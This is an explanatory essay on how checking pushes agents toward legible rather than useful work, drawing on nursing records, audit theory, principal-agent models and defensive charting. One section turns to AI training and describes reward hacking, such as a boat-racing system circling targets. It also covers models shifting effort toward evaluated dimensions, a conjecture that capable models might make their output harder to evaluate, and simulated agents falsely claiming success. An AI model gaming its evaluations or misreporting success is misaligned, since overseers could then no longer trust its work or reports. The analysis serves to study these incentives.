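# When agents work to be checkable rather than useful

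## What it means to work for the checker

People who expect someone to check their work often do it better. But they may also start to choose tasks because they are easy to check, and to write records mainly for the checker. Economists, sociologists and doctors have described this in many kinds of institution, and it now matters to AI developers, who train models by scoring their answers.

A nurse on a hospital ward might have one free hour to either sit with a patient who is frightened of an operation the next morning or complete a set of assessment forms. Even if sitting with the patient would do more good, it leaves nothing for an inspector to examine a month later, but the inspector can count the forms, see who signed them and when, and mark every blank box.

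The patient is the *principal*, the person or body for whom the work is done. The nurse is the *agent*, who does the work and chooses how. In other cases the agent is a bank, an official or an AI model. The inspector is the *verifier*, who judges the work. The verifier can also be a manager, a test suite (a set of automatic checks on a computer program) or a second AI model. *Usefulness* is how much the work achieves of what the principal wants, whether or not anyone can check it. *Legibility* is how easily a given verifier can tell whether the agent did the work well. The nurse's talk is more useful than the forms but less legible.

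Suppose the nurse chooses the talk and adds one line to the chart: "reassured patient before surgery". The inspector can't tell from this whether the nurse spent an hour at the bedside or looked round the door and left, so the check ends without settling whether the work was good or bad. This is an *unclear verdict*. It differs from a bad verdict, though a verifier may penalize both equally.

Talk leaves less of a record than other clinical work. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes a study that compared medical charts with audio recordings of the same consultations. Clinicians had charted 83% of their blood pressure checks, but only 31% of their advice on smoking and 29% of their counselling on alcohol. They hardly ever charted advice they had not given, but an auditor with only the charts would have greatly underestimated how often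 they advised patients about smoking. *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit* (2021) cites a finding that nurses also rarely document touch or its effect on patients.

### Three responses to a check

An inspector who finds a full chart may be looking at any of three situations, which are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

The nurse may have filled in the forms instead of talking with the patient. This is *substitution*, which means replacing more useful work with less useful work because the latter is easier to check. The forms may all be accurate, and a colleague may need some of them, but the conversation would have been more useful.

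Or the nurse may have talked to the patient and then written half a page about it that no colleague will ever need. This is *over-recording*. The record is true, but it took time to write and takes up the time of anyone who has to search through it for something else.

Or the nurse may have ticked the box for an assessment that nobody carried out, which is *false recording*. Over-recording and false recording both produce a *performative record*, which is made to satisfy a verifier and gives later readers little information about the work, or false information. Substitution can occur without one. Shortening the hospital's forms would reduce over-recording. Surprise inspections would deter false recording but might well make substitution worse.

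To detect false recording, somebody has to watch the work and compare it with the record. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) did this in two American emergency departments for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. Observers shadowed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits, with audio recorders running. The physicians thought the study was about how they used their time. Three others withdrew their data when they learned its real purpose. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the physicians had recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the recorded physical examinations that an observer could have seen.

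The confirmed share of symptom groups was low partly because more than half of the charts contained a stock sentence stating that all other symptoms were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all fourteen groups. Without that sentence, the share rises to 54.2%. Electronic systems also fill in much of this text automatically, so an unconfirmed entry is weak evidence that a physician meant to deceive. The examinations most relevant to a patient's complaint were usually supported. Among patients with an abdominal or urinary complaint, the abdominal or genitourinary examination on the chart lacked support in 3 of 55 cases, while the ear, nose and throat examination lacked support in 27 of 33.

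Over-recording has to be tested differently, by watching the readers, because watching the writer doesn't show whether anyone wants the record. Electronic record systems log every opening of a note, and *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (2021) used such a log to see who had opened each note, in what role and at what time. It excluded views by the patient's own team of physicians, on the assumption that these were part of writing the notes. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) examined the logs for 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The eye doctors opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of the notes available to them. The share may be higher on hospital wards. *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* (2021) cites a study in which physicians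 read 16% of nursing notes and other nurses read 38%.

An unread note may still be useful. An allergy record, for example, may sit unopened for ten years and then save a life. A log can show that a note went unread, but concluding that nobody needed it also requires judging its contents.

Substitution is the hardest of the three to catch, because the work the agent gave up never left a record. An investigator would have to know how agents spent their time with and without the check, and would need a way to measure how useful the abandoned work was without relying on the verifier.

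Surveys of "missed care", the nursing tasks that staff leave undone, look at first like evidence of this kind. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* (Griffiths, Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues, 2018) reviewed eighteen of them. In the studies that used the same thirteen-task questionnaire, nurses reported leaving comforting and talking to patients undone on their last shift more often than any other task. The share who reported this ranged from 46% in England to 82% in Germany.

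But nurses also often miss documentation, which we wouldn't expect if they were talking less with patients in order to satisfy inspectors. Documentation came third on the same list of thirteen. On another questionnaire, used in six of the studies, nurses reported full documentation as missed more often than emotional support. Later surveys are also mixed. In *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals* (2025), a South Korean study, 50.5% of nurses reported missed emotional support and 35.9% missed documentation, but the task they missed most was turning patients every two hours, which any nurse can log with a time. *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services* reports that comforting patients and documentation were both among the tasks nurses neglected most in 2018 and again in 2022.

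The thirteen-task questionnaire also covered only tasks left undone for lack of time, not whether nurses expected anyone to check them. Fourteen of the eighteen studies linked more missed care to fewer nurses, and Griffiths and colleagues point out that nurses short of time may put clinical tasks before conversation for sound medical reasons. A nurse who gives a drug on time and skips the chat may be doing what the patient would want. The surveys show that nurses talk less with patients when time is short, but not whether checking has anything to do with it.

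Suliman, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity*, came closer to that question. They surveyed 105 nurses in one Israeli hospital at the end of three separate shifts. Each nurse rated how much they had expected to have to explain their results, and their decisions, to someone such as the head nurse. Neither expectation had a direct effect on how much care the nurses missed, but there was a small effect that depended on how complex the task was. Nurses who felt answerable for their results missed less care on simple tasks, and those who felt answerable for their decisions missed less on complex tasks.

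This is evidence against any simple claim that being answerable makes nurses neglect patients. But it doesn't rule out substitution, because the measure of missed care was an average over 22 tasks. A nurse who gave up one task to finish another would keep the same average.

### Why penalize an unclear verdict

A verifier might penalize unclear verdicts, even though the penalty could drive the nurse away from the bedside, because agents have a good deal of control over how clear their work is.

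If an inspector fails an entry only on proof that it is wrong, a nurse who has skipped an assessment can safely write something that nobody could disprove. A small change in wording can be enough. In an example from Berdahl and colleagues, "lungs clear to auscultation" implies that the physician listened to the chest with a stethoscope, which an observer can check, while "respirations unlabored" doesn't imply any visible act. Of the 1,701 examinations of a body system in their charts, 15.9% contained only uncheckable statements of this kind.

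These phrases are ordinary remarks about a patient's breathing, and there is no sign that the physicians chose them to hide anything. But a physician who did have something to hide would write the same words, so a verifier can't tell the two cases apart. The researchers could leave these entries out of their count, but an insurer has to decide whether to pay for the examination. If the insurer always accepts vague entries, careless physicians will learn to write them.

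A penalty removes that refuge and gives honest agents a reason to clarify whatever they easily can. The nurse might write down when the talk took place, what the patient was afraid of and which question the surgeon should answer in the morning. The inspector can then follow up on these details, which are also useful to the night nurse.

The problem arises when no quick note could show whether the work was done well. The nurse can describe the conversation at length and the inspector still won't know whether it was any good. Under a penalty, a nurse in that position does better by spending the hour on something else, however honest and skilled the nurse may be. The inspector could sit in on the conversation or interview the patient afterwards, but that takes a lot of work. Berdahl's team trained ten students and also used two senior physicians to observe a few hundred visits. The next section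 calculates how large a penalty it takes to change the agent's choice.

### The audit society and Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and "value for money" audits joined the financial audit. Power's central observation is that organizations rearrange themselves before an audit, setting up controls and reports for the auditors to inspect.

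*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) summarizes the many kinds of damage critics have since identified: staff attend to procedure at the expense of purpose, bureaucracy grows in the name of efficiency, and trust in professional judgment declines. Yet Power has never opposed auditing itself. In a 1994 article for The Independent, Power wrote that public bodies and businesses have strong tendencies towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight, and that very demanding audits are sometimes necessary. Power's complaint was that Britain had stretched a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other forms of accountability. In the 2019 paper, Power goes further in defending auditing, arguing that accounting for a value can give it a visibility inside an organization that it would otherwise lack.

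*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) addresses three weak points that critics raised in the thesis: a reliance on British examples, the lack of any account of the mechanism, and "sampling on the dependent variable", which means picking cases because the effect is present in them. The last charge is serious because someone who collects only audits that went wrong will find distortion in every one and learn nothing about how common it is.

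Goodhart's law is a shorter version of this worry: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made this wording famous in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. The law covers all three responses on the ward without distinguishing them. A hospital that rewards completed forms will get more of them, and the count will become a worse guide to patient care whether the extra forms are false, unneeded or filled in during time taken from a patient.

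### Legible to whom?

How legible work is depends on the verifier. The inspector can't judge the conversation, but the patient knows by the end of it whether it helped, and a senior nurse in the next bay could judge it fairly well. Researchers with the audio recordings could hear the smoking advice that was missing from most of the charts. So no task is uncheckable in itself, and a principal who worries that some kind of work is being neglected can sometimes change the verifier rather than the work.

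Legibility and usefulness often go together. A nurse who charts a drug dose and its time makes the work easier to inspect and keeps the next nurse from giving the dose again. Pressure from an inspector to keep such records therefore also helps the patient.

Being checkable conflicts with being useful in the nurse's case because time is short, because the inspector can see only some of what the patient needs, and because the nurse's standing depends on what the inspector sees. With two free hours, the nurse would do both jobs. If the inspector asked patients how they had been treated, the talk would count in the inspection. And if the inspection had no consequences, the nurse could ignore it.

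## How a penalty for unclear results changes what an agent chooses

Suppose an agent earns the full value of its work when the verifier can reach a clear verdict, and loses an amount p when the verdict is unclear. Real work of any kind takes effort, which reduces the agent's payoff by 3. The agent can also decline the work, for a payoff of 0.

The agent can choose among three jobs. Direct work, like the nurse's hour at the bedside, is worth 10 to the principal, but the verifier can settle only half of it. A heavily documented version is worth 5, because the writing takes time away from the patient, and the verifier can settle 90% of it. A simple job is worth 4, and the verifier can settle 95% of it. The agent does all three honestly and well, so an unclear verdict in this example never means the work was bad.

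With direct work, the agent is equally likely to earn 10 or lose p. After subtracting 3 for effort, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5p − 3 = 2 − 0.5p. The same calculation gives the other two rows.

| Work | Value to the principal | Share the verifier can settle | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 50% | 2 − 0.5p |
| Heavily documented | 5 | 90% | 1.5 − 0.1p |
| Simple | 4 | 95% | 0.8 − 0.05p |

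With no penalty, direct work gives the agent the largest gain. Each extra unit of the penalty p reduces that gain by 0.5 but reduces the gain from the documented version by only 0.1, so the agent switches to the documented version at p = 1.25. It stays with that version up to p = 14, does the simple job up to p = 16, and declines to work above that. The value to the principal falls from 10 with direct work to 5 with the documented version, 4 with the simple job, and 0 when the agent declines, even though the agent's honesty and skill don't change.

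A penalty of 1.25 is only an eighth of the value of direct work. A principal who saw an unclear verdict as a minor failing, and so set a small penalty for it, could lose half the value of the work without noticing. The verifier's figures would even improve, because the share of settled verdicts would rise from 50% to 90%.

The penalty can take forms other than a fine for vagueness. In public purchasing, it can arise because one procedure involves more checks than another, and so more chances to fail. In Előd Takáts's model of money-laundering rules, the penalty is a fine for failing to report a suspicious transaction, which leads banks to report too many transactions.

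### Giving no credit is different from imposing a penalty

A principal who wanted to protect direct work might reward unclear verdicts instead, but that can also go wrong. Suppose an unclear verdict earns a credit, c. The agent could then hand in vague filler that took no effort and that nobody could judge, and earn c every time. Direct work earns 2 + 0.5c, because its verdict is unclear only half the time. Once c is above 4, filler earns the agent the most, and the principal gets nothing useful.

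So the agent does direct work anywhere between a credit of 4 and a penalty of 1.25. That range includes giving no credit, in which case filler earns the agent nothing and direct work still gains it 2.

Giving no credit for unclear results still shifts the choice slightly toward documented work. The agent receives an average credit of 5 for direct work worth 10 and 4.5 for documented work worth 5, so it narrowly favors direct work. If the verifier could settle only 40% of the direct work, the agent would switch to the documented version even without a penalty.

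The best reason to go further and impose a penalty is that bluffing sometimes works. Suppose filler has a 10% chance of passing for good direct work and earning 10. Without a penalty, someone who can't do the real work would gain 1 on average by bluffing, and only a penalty above about 1.11 would make it a losing bet. Only a narrow range of penalties, between 1.11 and 1.25, deters bluffers while honest agents still do direct work. If filler passes 20% of the time, the penalty has to reach 2.5, and by then the honest agents have all moved to the documented version.

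### When documentation costs little

The penalty's effect depends heavily on how much usefulness the agent gives up to make its work checkable. Suppose a good note takes only a few minutes, so the documented version is worth 9 rather than 5. The agent's expected gain from it becomes 5.1 − 0.1p. The agent now prefers it to direct work even without a penalty, and keeps choosing it until p reaches 51. Over that range, the principal gets 9 instead of 10, and the verifier can reach a clear verdict nine times in ten.

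In this version legibility and usefulness largely coincide, and even a heavy penalty does little harm. So a penalty is not bad merely because it makes people write more down.

### Why weaker incentives can be better

The example takes the reward scheme as given. The best-known analysis of which scheme a principal should choose is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The two economists wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output.

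Earlier models mostly gave the agent a single task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several. Their main example is a teacher. A standardized test measures how well pupils learn basic skills, but not whether they learn to think creatively. The school must decide whether to pay the teacher a bonus based on test scores.

A teacher who gets a bonus for test scores will put more effort into test material, until the extra bonus no longer justifies the extra effort. If teaching test material and teaching creative thinking draw on the same hours and energy, the teacher will put less into creative thinking. The school has no measure of creative thinking on which to base a second bonus, so it can only counter this by making the test bonus smaller.

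If the test is accurate, the best bonus is B₁ − k × B₂, where B₁ is what a little more effort on basic skills is worth to the school, B₂ is the same for creative thinking, and k is how much effort the teacher withdraws from creative thinking for each extra unit spent on the test. (Holmstrom and Milgrom divide this by a further term, which shrinks the bonus when the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.) If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what the basic skills are worth. If creative thinking is worth 3 instead, the best bonus is −0.5, so the school should pay teachers less when scores go up.

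The right bonus depends on the sign of k. Teaching pupils to read may make it easier to teach them to reason. In that case k is negative, and the school should pay a larger bonus than the value of the basic skills alone would justify. This case corresponds to the documented version worth 9.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder to renovate a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and they assume that a job done without any of these is worthless. They prove that the homeowner should then pay a fixed price, with no bonus for finishing on time. At a fixed price, the builder will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for the right mix. Even a small bonus for punctuality would make the builder focus entirely on the deadline.

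This proof depends on the assumption that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do some without any incentive. Economists don't usually assume this, and the usual agent in economic theory would do no work for a fixed wage. The result therefore supports fixed pay for a nurse only if the nurse would sit with patients without an incentive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is suggestive at best. Manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and those that do often monitor quality closely. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent ones when individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the theory but could have other causes. In the builder's case, Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves suggest another explanation, which is that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline clause would soon be void.

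They also propose dividing up the jobs while keeping the measures the same. One worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another takes the rest, with weak ones. A hospital could give the forms to a clerk with strict targets and leave the nurse with the patient. This only works if the tasks can be separated. For example, a clerk can't record a conversation that only the nurse heard.

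In all these cases, the unmeasured task earns no bonus. A penalty for unclear verdicts is harsher because the agent loses reward for doing work that is hard to judge.

A penalty for unclear verdicts also differs from ordinary measurement error, because random errors cancel out, while the penalty always falls hardest on the same kind of work. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studied a principal whose measure of each task is noisy but right on average. The agents care only about their average pay, and doubling all their efforts multiplies their costs by a fixed factor. The best bonus for each task is then the same fraction of its true value, so the agents have no reason to favour one task over another.

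### From pay to AI training

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied the multitask result to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which they give it a numerical reward for some behaviour and adjust it to earn more. The paper compared this reward to a contract that can't cover everything the parties care about. In one of its examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

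Their counterpart to the teacher example is a self-driving car. It is fairly easy for a developer to reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. So it may be better to reward speed less than the developer could, and sometimes to leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explained why incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases, because law and custom fill the gap. A robot rewarded for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They thought AI systems would need some way to draw on those outside norms.

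*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turns the analogy into a theorem. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the principal wanted. Wang and Huang assume that an answer's quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the AI model responds to the evaluation and has a limited budget of effort. They treat the model as if it gave some weight to what the principal values and some to what the evaluation rewards. Only the principal's values count on a dimension the evaluation leaves out, so the model puts less effort into that dimension than the principal would want, provided the ideal plan gives some effort to every dimension.

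Wang and Huang call this inevitable, but it may be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the evaluation covers only one of them, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is 50:50, but a model that gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the principal's values will put 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension. The principal loses only about 5% of the total value, because the first bit of effort on the neglected dimension does the most good. If the evaluation gets nine-tenths of the weight, the evaluated dimension gets about 99% of the effort and the loss is about 23%.

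Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget of effort, so in their model a check can move effort from one place to another but can't make a lazy agent work harder, which is the main reason people check on each other. Wang and Huang also compare the result with an ideal allocation rather than with what would happen if nobody evaluated the work. Their theorem therefore doesn't show whether a principal would be better off with fewer checks.

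With a fifth assumption, they argue that the problem grows as models gain tools such as web search or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and a hundred give at least 5,050. A developer who could run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. This is a reasonable worry, but the count gives every dimension equal weight, and most of those pairs may make very little difference to the user.

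Their argument against a single overall score is weaker. They argue that one number can cover only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the judge, but in their own framework the model maximizes a single number that adds up many dimensions. Distortion depends on which qualities raise the score, and by how much. An overall score that rose with everything the principal cared about, in the right proportions, would cause no distortion.

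Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable model would start putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate. If so, generous credit for unclear verdicts would be especially dangerous, because it would reward that effort.

### Watching the work or waiting for the result

A verifier can watch what the agent does or wait to see how things turn out. Prat (2002) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that watching the agent's actions can leave the principal worse off, even though actions and outcomes both seem like useful sources of information.

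Prat's agent is an expert who wants to look competent. The world is equally likely to change or stay the same, and the expert must act on one of these possibilities. Half of all experts are good. A good expert always sees a coming change, but when no change is coming, their hunch is no better than a coin toss. A bad expert's hunch is never better than a coin toss.

If the principal sees only whether the decision turned out well, experts do best to follow their own hunches, and they are right five times in eight.

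Suppose the principal also sees what the expert decided. Only a bad expert misses a real change, but a good or bad one could act on a change that never comes. So acting as if a change is coming is always the safer way to look competent, and experts will want to do it whatever they privately think. But if they all do this, they are right only half the time, and the principal can no longer tell who is good.

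This happens only when one action looks much smarter than the other. If the two look similar, experts go on following their hunches, and a principal who sees their decisions is better at picking out the good experts. Experts are also more likely to follow their hunches if the principal is likely to see the results, since an expert who acts against an honest hunch will more often turn out to be wrong. If the principal never sees results, watching actions does only harm in Prat's model. Hospital inspectors are close to that case when they can see which assessments a nurse recorded but not whether the patient was less afraid.

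The principal may find it hard not to check afterwards which action the expert took, though, because the smarter one action looks, the more the principal could learn by checking. An expert who expects the principal to check will conform anyway.

Prat's conformity result concerns experts who have no opportunity to be lazy or to steal, so watching them can't make them work harder or more honestly. Prat acknowledges that in the standard model of hidden effort, extra information never hurts the principal, and cites studies of politics and corporate governance that fit the usual view that transparency helps. The result is a reason to be careful about watching experts whose main problem is judgement, but it has little bearing on agents whose main problem is effort.

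### Experts who must explain themselves to outsiders

Philosophers have also worried about overseers who lack the expertise to judge what they see. O'Neill (2002) defended the importance of trust in public life in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from that year's BBC Reith Lectures. Times Higher Education's *In the news* reported O'Neill's complaint that a deluge of inspectors, auditors and regulators had created a climate of suspicion. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes O'Neill's warning that people who expect everything they write to become public "may massage the truth".

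In O'Neill's account, experts keep doing what they think best and make up reasons that the public will accept. Nguyen thinks this understates the problem, because experts may also change what they do.

The argument is that public oversight requires experts to justify their actions to people who don't share their training, and many of their real reasons won't work for this purpose. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, but may not be able to explain how. So experts come under pressure to find reasons that outsiders can follow, and in time they may start acting on those reasons instead.

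Nguyen distinguishes several degrees of this. Congress complained that plays funded by the US National Endowment for the Arts did badly at the box office. The Endowment might have kept choosing plays for their artistic merit and invented a commercial case for each one, except that ticket sales were public. It might instead have chosen on merit from among plays likely to sell reasonably well, or set out to fund hits. In the hospital ward example, inventing a case corresponds to false recording, and setting out to fund hits corresponds to substitution.

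In the extreme case, the experts stop noticing any conflict. Nguyen cites research on American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. When a magazine began publishing rankings, administrators at first weighed them against the other things they valued. Within a decade, most seemed to have made the ranking their main goal.

Sometimes the measure gets worse when the outcome improves. Nguyen explains that the US State Department's reports on human trafficking credit countries for arresting and convicting traffickers. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so it may appear to be failing.

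Nguyen admits that experts also fail when nobody holds them to account. Arts administrators may give grants to their friends, and academics may drift into questions that matter to no one. Outsiders wanted oversight because they can't easily tell these failures apart from good work whose value they don't understand. Nguyen concludes that we need both trust and transparency, and that each has a real drawback.

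That seems right, but it leaves open which drawback is larger in a given case, and Nguyen's examples don't help much with this. They were chosen to show clearly the damage a measure can do, so they are open to the same complaint that critics made about Power's audits. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favouring some states over others. The new method left out values that the engineers had once considered, but if the accusations were fair, it may still have led to better decisions. To find out, we would need to know how much favouritism there was before and after the change.

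Experts also don't always understand the relevant values best. Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but not about what those patients want from their lives. Nguyen makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers may know a lot about machine learning without being experts on fairness. In such cases, outside scrutiny can correct the experts' aims.

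One compromise is to have experts check each other. A philosophy department, for example, could send samples of its students' writing to philosophers elsewhere. The worked example suggests this could make a large difference. If a better verifier could settle 80% of direct work instead of 50%, the agent would keep doing it up to a penalty of 25, rather than 1.25. But as Nguyen notes, this won't satisfy a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless.

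### The cost of checking

Better verifiers also tend to cost more, which the worked example ignores. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, included that cost in a computer simulation from November 2026. The agent was a set of equations for how hard it would work and how often it would falsely claim success, and the simulation used no real AI model. Su ran each set of rules twenty times, with 3,000 tasks per run.

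With no bonus and no checking, the agent succeeded at 54.4% of tasks, and a third of its claims of success were false. Adding a bonus for every claimed success changed almost nothing except how much the principal paid. When Su instead checked every task and paid bonuses for verified success, the success rate rose to 63.2% and false claims fell to 14.8%. But the return (the value of successful work divided by the resources used) fell from 7.09 to 5.06. Su concludes that "verification alone is not enough".

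The result depends heavily on the prices Su assumed. Resources used per task rose from 0.322 to 0.524, and nearly all of that increase came from the 0.2 fee Su set for a basic check. At a fee of about 0.05, the return would have been as high as without checking. Although the return on resources fell, the value of the work minus the resources used, before bonuses, rose by about 8% per task. The scheme loses money only if the bonuses count as cash, and Su's main accounting treats them as credits for computing time.

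Su also did not test verification on its own, since the same scheme introduced a guaranteed budget and a small reward for long service. A fuller scheme, which also matched resources to tasks and varied the amount of checking, raised the return to 16.67. Part of that gain came from assuming that the agent would be more motivated under it.

The simulated agent also had to take each task it was given. It could slack or lie, but it could not swap a useful task for one that was easier to check. The simulation therefore illustrates that the burden of checking every task can outweigh the benefit, but it does not test whether checking leads agents to make that swap.

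Su ran a separate experiment with two real language models and 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the models' instructions had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded, whereas giving them more computing resources on the hardest tasks raised success from 60% to 100%. Telling a model that it will lose points for unclear work may therefore do little. A penalty included in the training score works differently, because training changes the model to earn a higher score.

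## Defensive charting and the growth of clinical notes

Doctors and nurses often learn early in their careers the rule that if something wasn't documented, it wasn't done. The rule makes sense as a warning about how a verifier will read the chart, but it is false as a description of clinical work. Clinicians in the recorded consultations described earlier charted less than a third of the advice they gave on smoking.

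Suppose a patient's wound becomes infected and the patient sues two years later. The nurse remembers checking the wound every four hours, but the chart shows only two checks that day and nobody else remembers, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the nurse did the others. Under the rule, the nurse should expect a court or the hospital's own reviewers to treat the gap as neglect, and so to penalize the nurse even though the evidence is unclear. A court might believe the nurse, but nurses who expect the worst will write more down.

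*Defensive charting* means writing records mainly to protect against a lawsuit or complaint. An extra line takes the writer a few seconds, but it creates most of the extra work for colleagues who search the chart later, and it doesn't protect them. A sensible clinician may therefore keep adding lines long after the chart has become harder to use.

The extra text doesn't always protect the writer. Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier (2022), in *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, urge their fellow neurologists to abandon the rule. They warn that a pre-filled template can record a normal result for part of an examination the doctor never did, which invites litigation.

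### Fear of lawsuits and complaints

Defensive charting is one kind of *defensive medicine*, in which clinicians change what they do to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or complaint. They might order a scan they think is pointless, or avoid a patient whose case could go badly. In many surveys, 80% to 90% of clinicians say they practise defensively.

*Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) examines what clinicians mean by this. It reviews 17 qualitative studies in which doctors, midwives and nurses described their work in their own words. Seven came from the UK and only one from the United States, and ten concerned childbirth.

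The change clinicians mentioned most often was writing more documentation. A midwife in New Zealand said, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself." But few could name a treatment they had given for defensive reasons, apart from caesarean sections. Some felt that the emphasis on correct records took away from care, especially emotional support, and a Swiss obstetrician complained of spending more time proving the work than looking after patients. These clinicians were describing documentation replacing care, though nobody measured how much.

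Yet Lorenc and colleagues doubt that lawsuits are the main cause. Relatively few of the clinicians had faced one, and their fear often seemed to come from hearsay. Every family doctor in a Danish study had been involved in a complaint at some point, but most thought the complaints unjustified. The experience didn't seem to have changed their practice much. They did resent the paperwork that government policy required for appraising the quality of their work. Other clinicians were afraid of harming a patient, whether or not anyone complained. In one exchange, a colleague told a doctor who spoke of playing safe that this had nothing to do with complaints.

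The review included only studies that focused on lawsuits or complaints. Such studies probably attract clinicians with strong feelings about the law, yet other motives still came up often. The review also found some good effects. A few clinicians said that worrying about complaints had made them explain more to patients and take more care over consent.

If the fear is this diffuse, making lawsuits rarer may not shorten many notes. Research on legal reform is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Lorenc and colleagues cite a systematic review of measures such as caps on compensation. About half the studies in the review found lower health spending, and the other half found no significant effect. Spending is a poor guide to charting because a longer note costs an insurer more only if it also raises the bill.

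*Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals* (Eren and Demir, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which 394 nurses in Türkiye answered questions about their own habits in April 2023. 94.4% said they frequently or always kept more detailed records. Only seven had ever faced a malpractice lawsuit, although 79% believed that such lawsuits affect how nurses perform.

The nurses weren't asked why they kept more detailed records, so the 94.4% includes those who write detailed notes because the next shift needs them. The question also didn't specify what the records were more detailed than. An earlier survey by Turan and Kaya, which Eren and Demir cite, included the motive in its question, and 65.5% of its nurses said they always documented care more extensively to protect themselves from malpractice allegations.

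Self-report is a particular problem here. In the Turkish survey, 83% of nurses also said that they frequently or always spent more time with patients to protect themselves from claims. If that is accurate, fear of lawsuits leads nurses to spend more time with patients as well as on charting. But it is hard to see how they would find time for both, and both reflect well on the nurses who report them. Far fewer admitted to avoiding patients who might sue or giving medicines they thought unnecessary. The nurses also received the questionnaire through their managers and workplace message groups, and the response rate is unknown.

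### Payment by the item

For decades, American clinicians also had a financial reason to write long notes. Insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 to 5, and the highest level can bring in up to ten times as much as the lowest. From 1995, the level depended partly on how many "bullet points" the note contained, such as symptoms the doctor asked about and body systems the doctor examined.

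Insurers can't easily judge how well a doctor thought about a case, so they count bullet points, and a doctor who solved a difficult problem and wrote four clear sentences might earn less than one who worked through a list. The rules also help explain why so many of the emergency department charts described earlier contained a stock sentence that all other symptoms were negative.

Unlike the fear of a lawsuit, this incentive applies to every visit, including those where nothing goes wrong, and it pays within weeks. It is also mainly American. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians do three times as much documentation as those in other medically advanced countries. The estimate is consistent with the billing explanation, but those countries also differ from the US in how often patients sue and which record systems hospitals use.

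For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a sociologist and a researcher with a surgical background spent about 100 hours observing trauma and emergency surgery teams at a teaching hospital and interviewed 15 of the staff. When asked why notes were so long, the surgeons mostly blamed unclear billing requirements. One said, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another had designed the department's templates by going through every financial and legal requirement and trying to satisfy them all.

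A third surgeon complained that the hospital's coders, who turn notes into bills, insisted on a record of the depth and width of each removal of dead tissue. The surgeon was fairly sure no rule required this, but US billing codes for the procedure do vary with depth and area, so the coders may have been right. Either way, surgeons who don't know what an insurer will accept have good reason to write down everything the insurer might require.

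These interviews show what surgeons in one department believed. They can't show how much shorter the notes would be under other rules.

### A decade of longer notes

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.7 million notes that 6,228 authors wrote at a university medical centre in Oregon between 2009 and 2018. The median note grew from 401 words to 642. Among the roughly one million notes that could be compared with the same author's previous note on the same patient, the median share of words repeated in the same order rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

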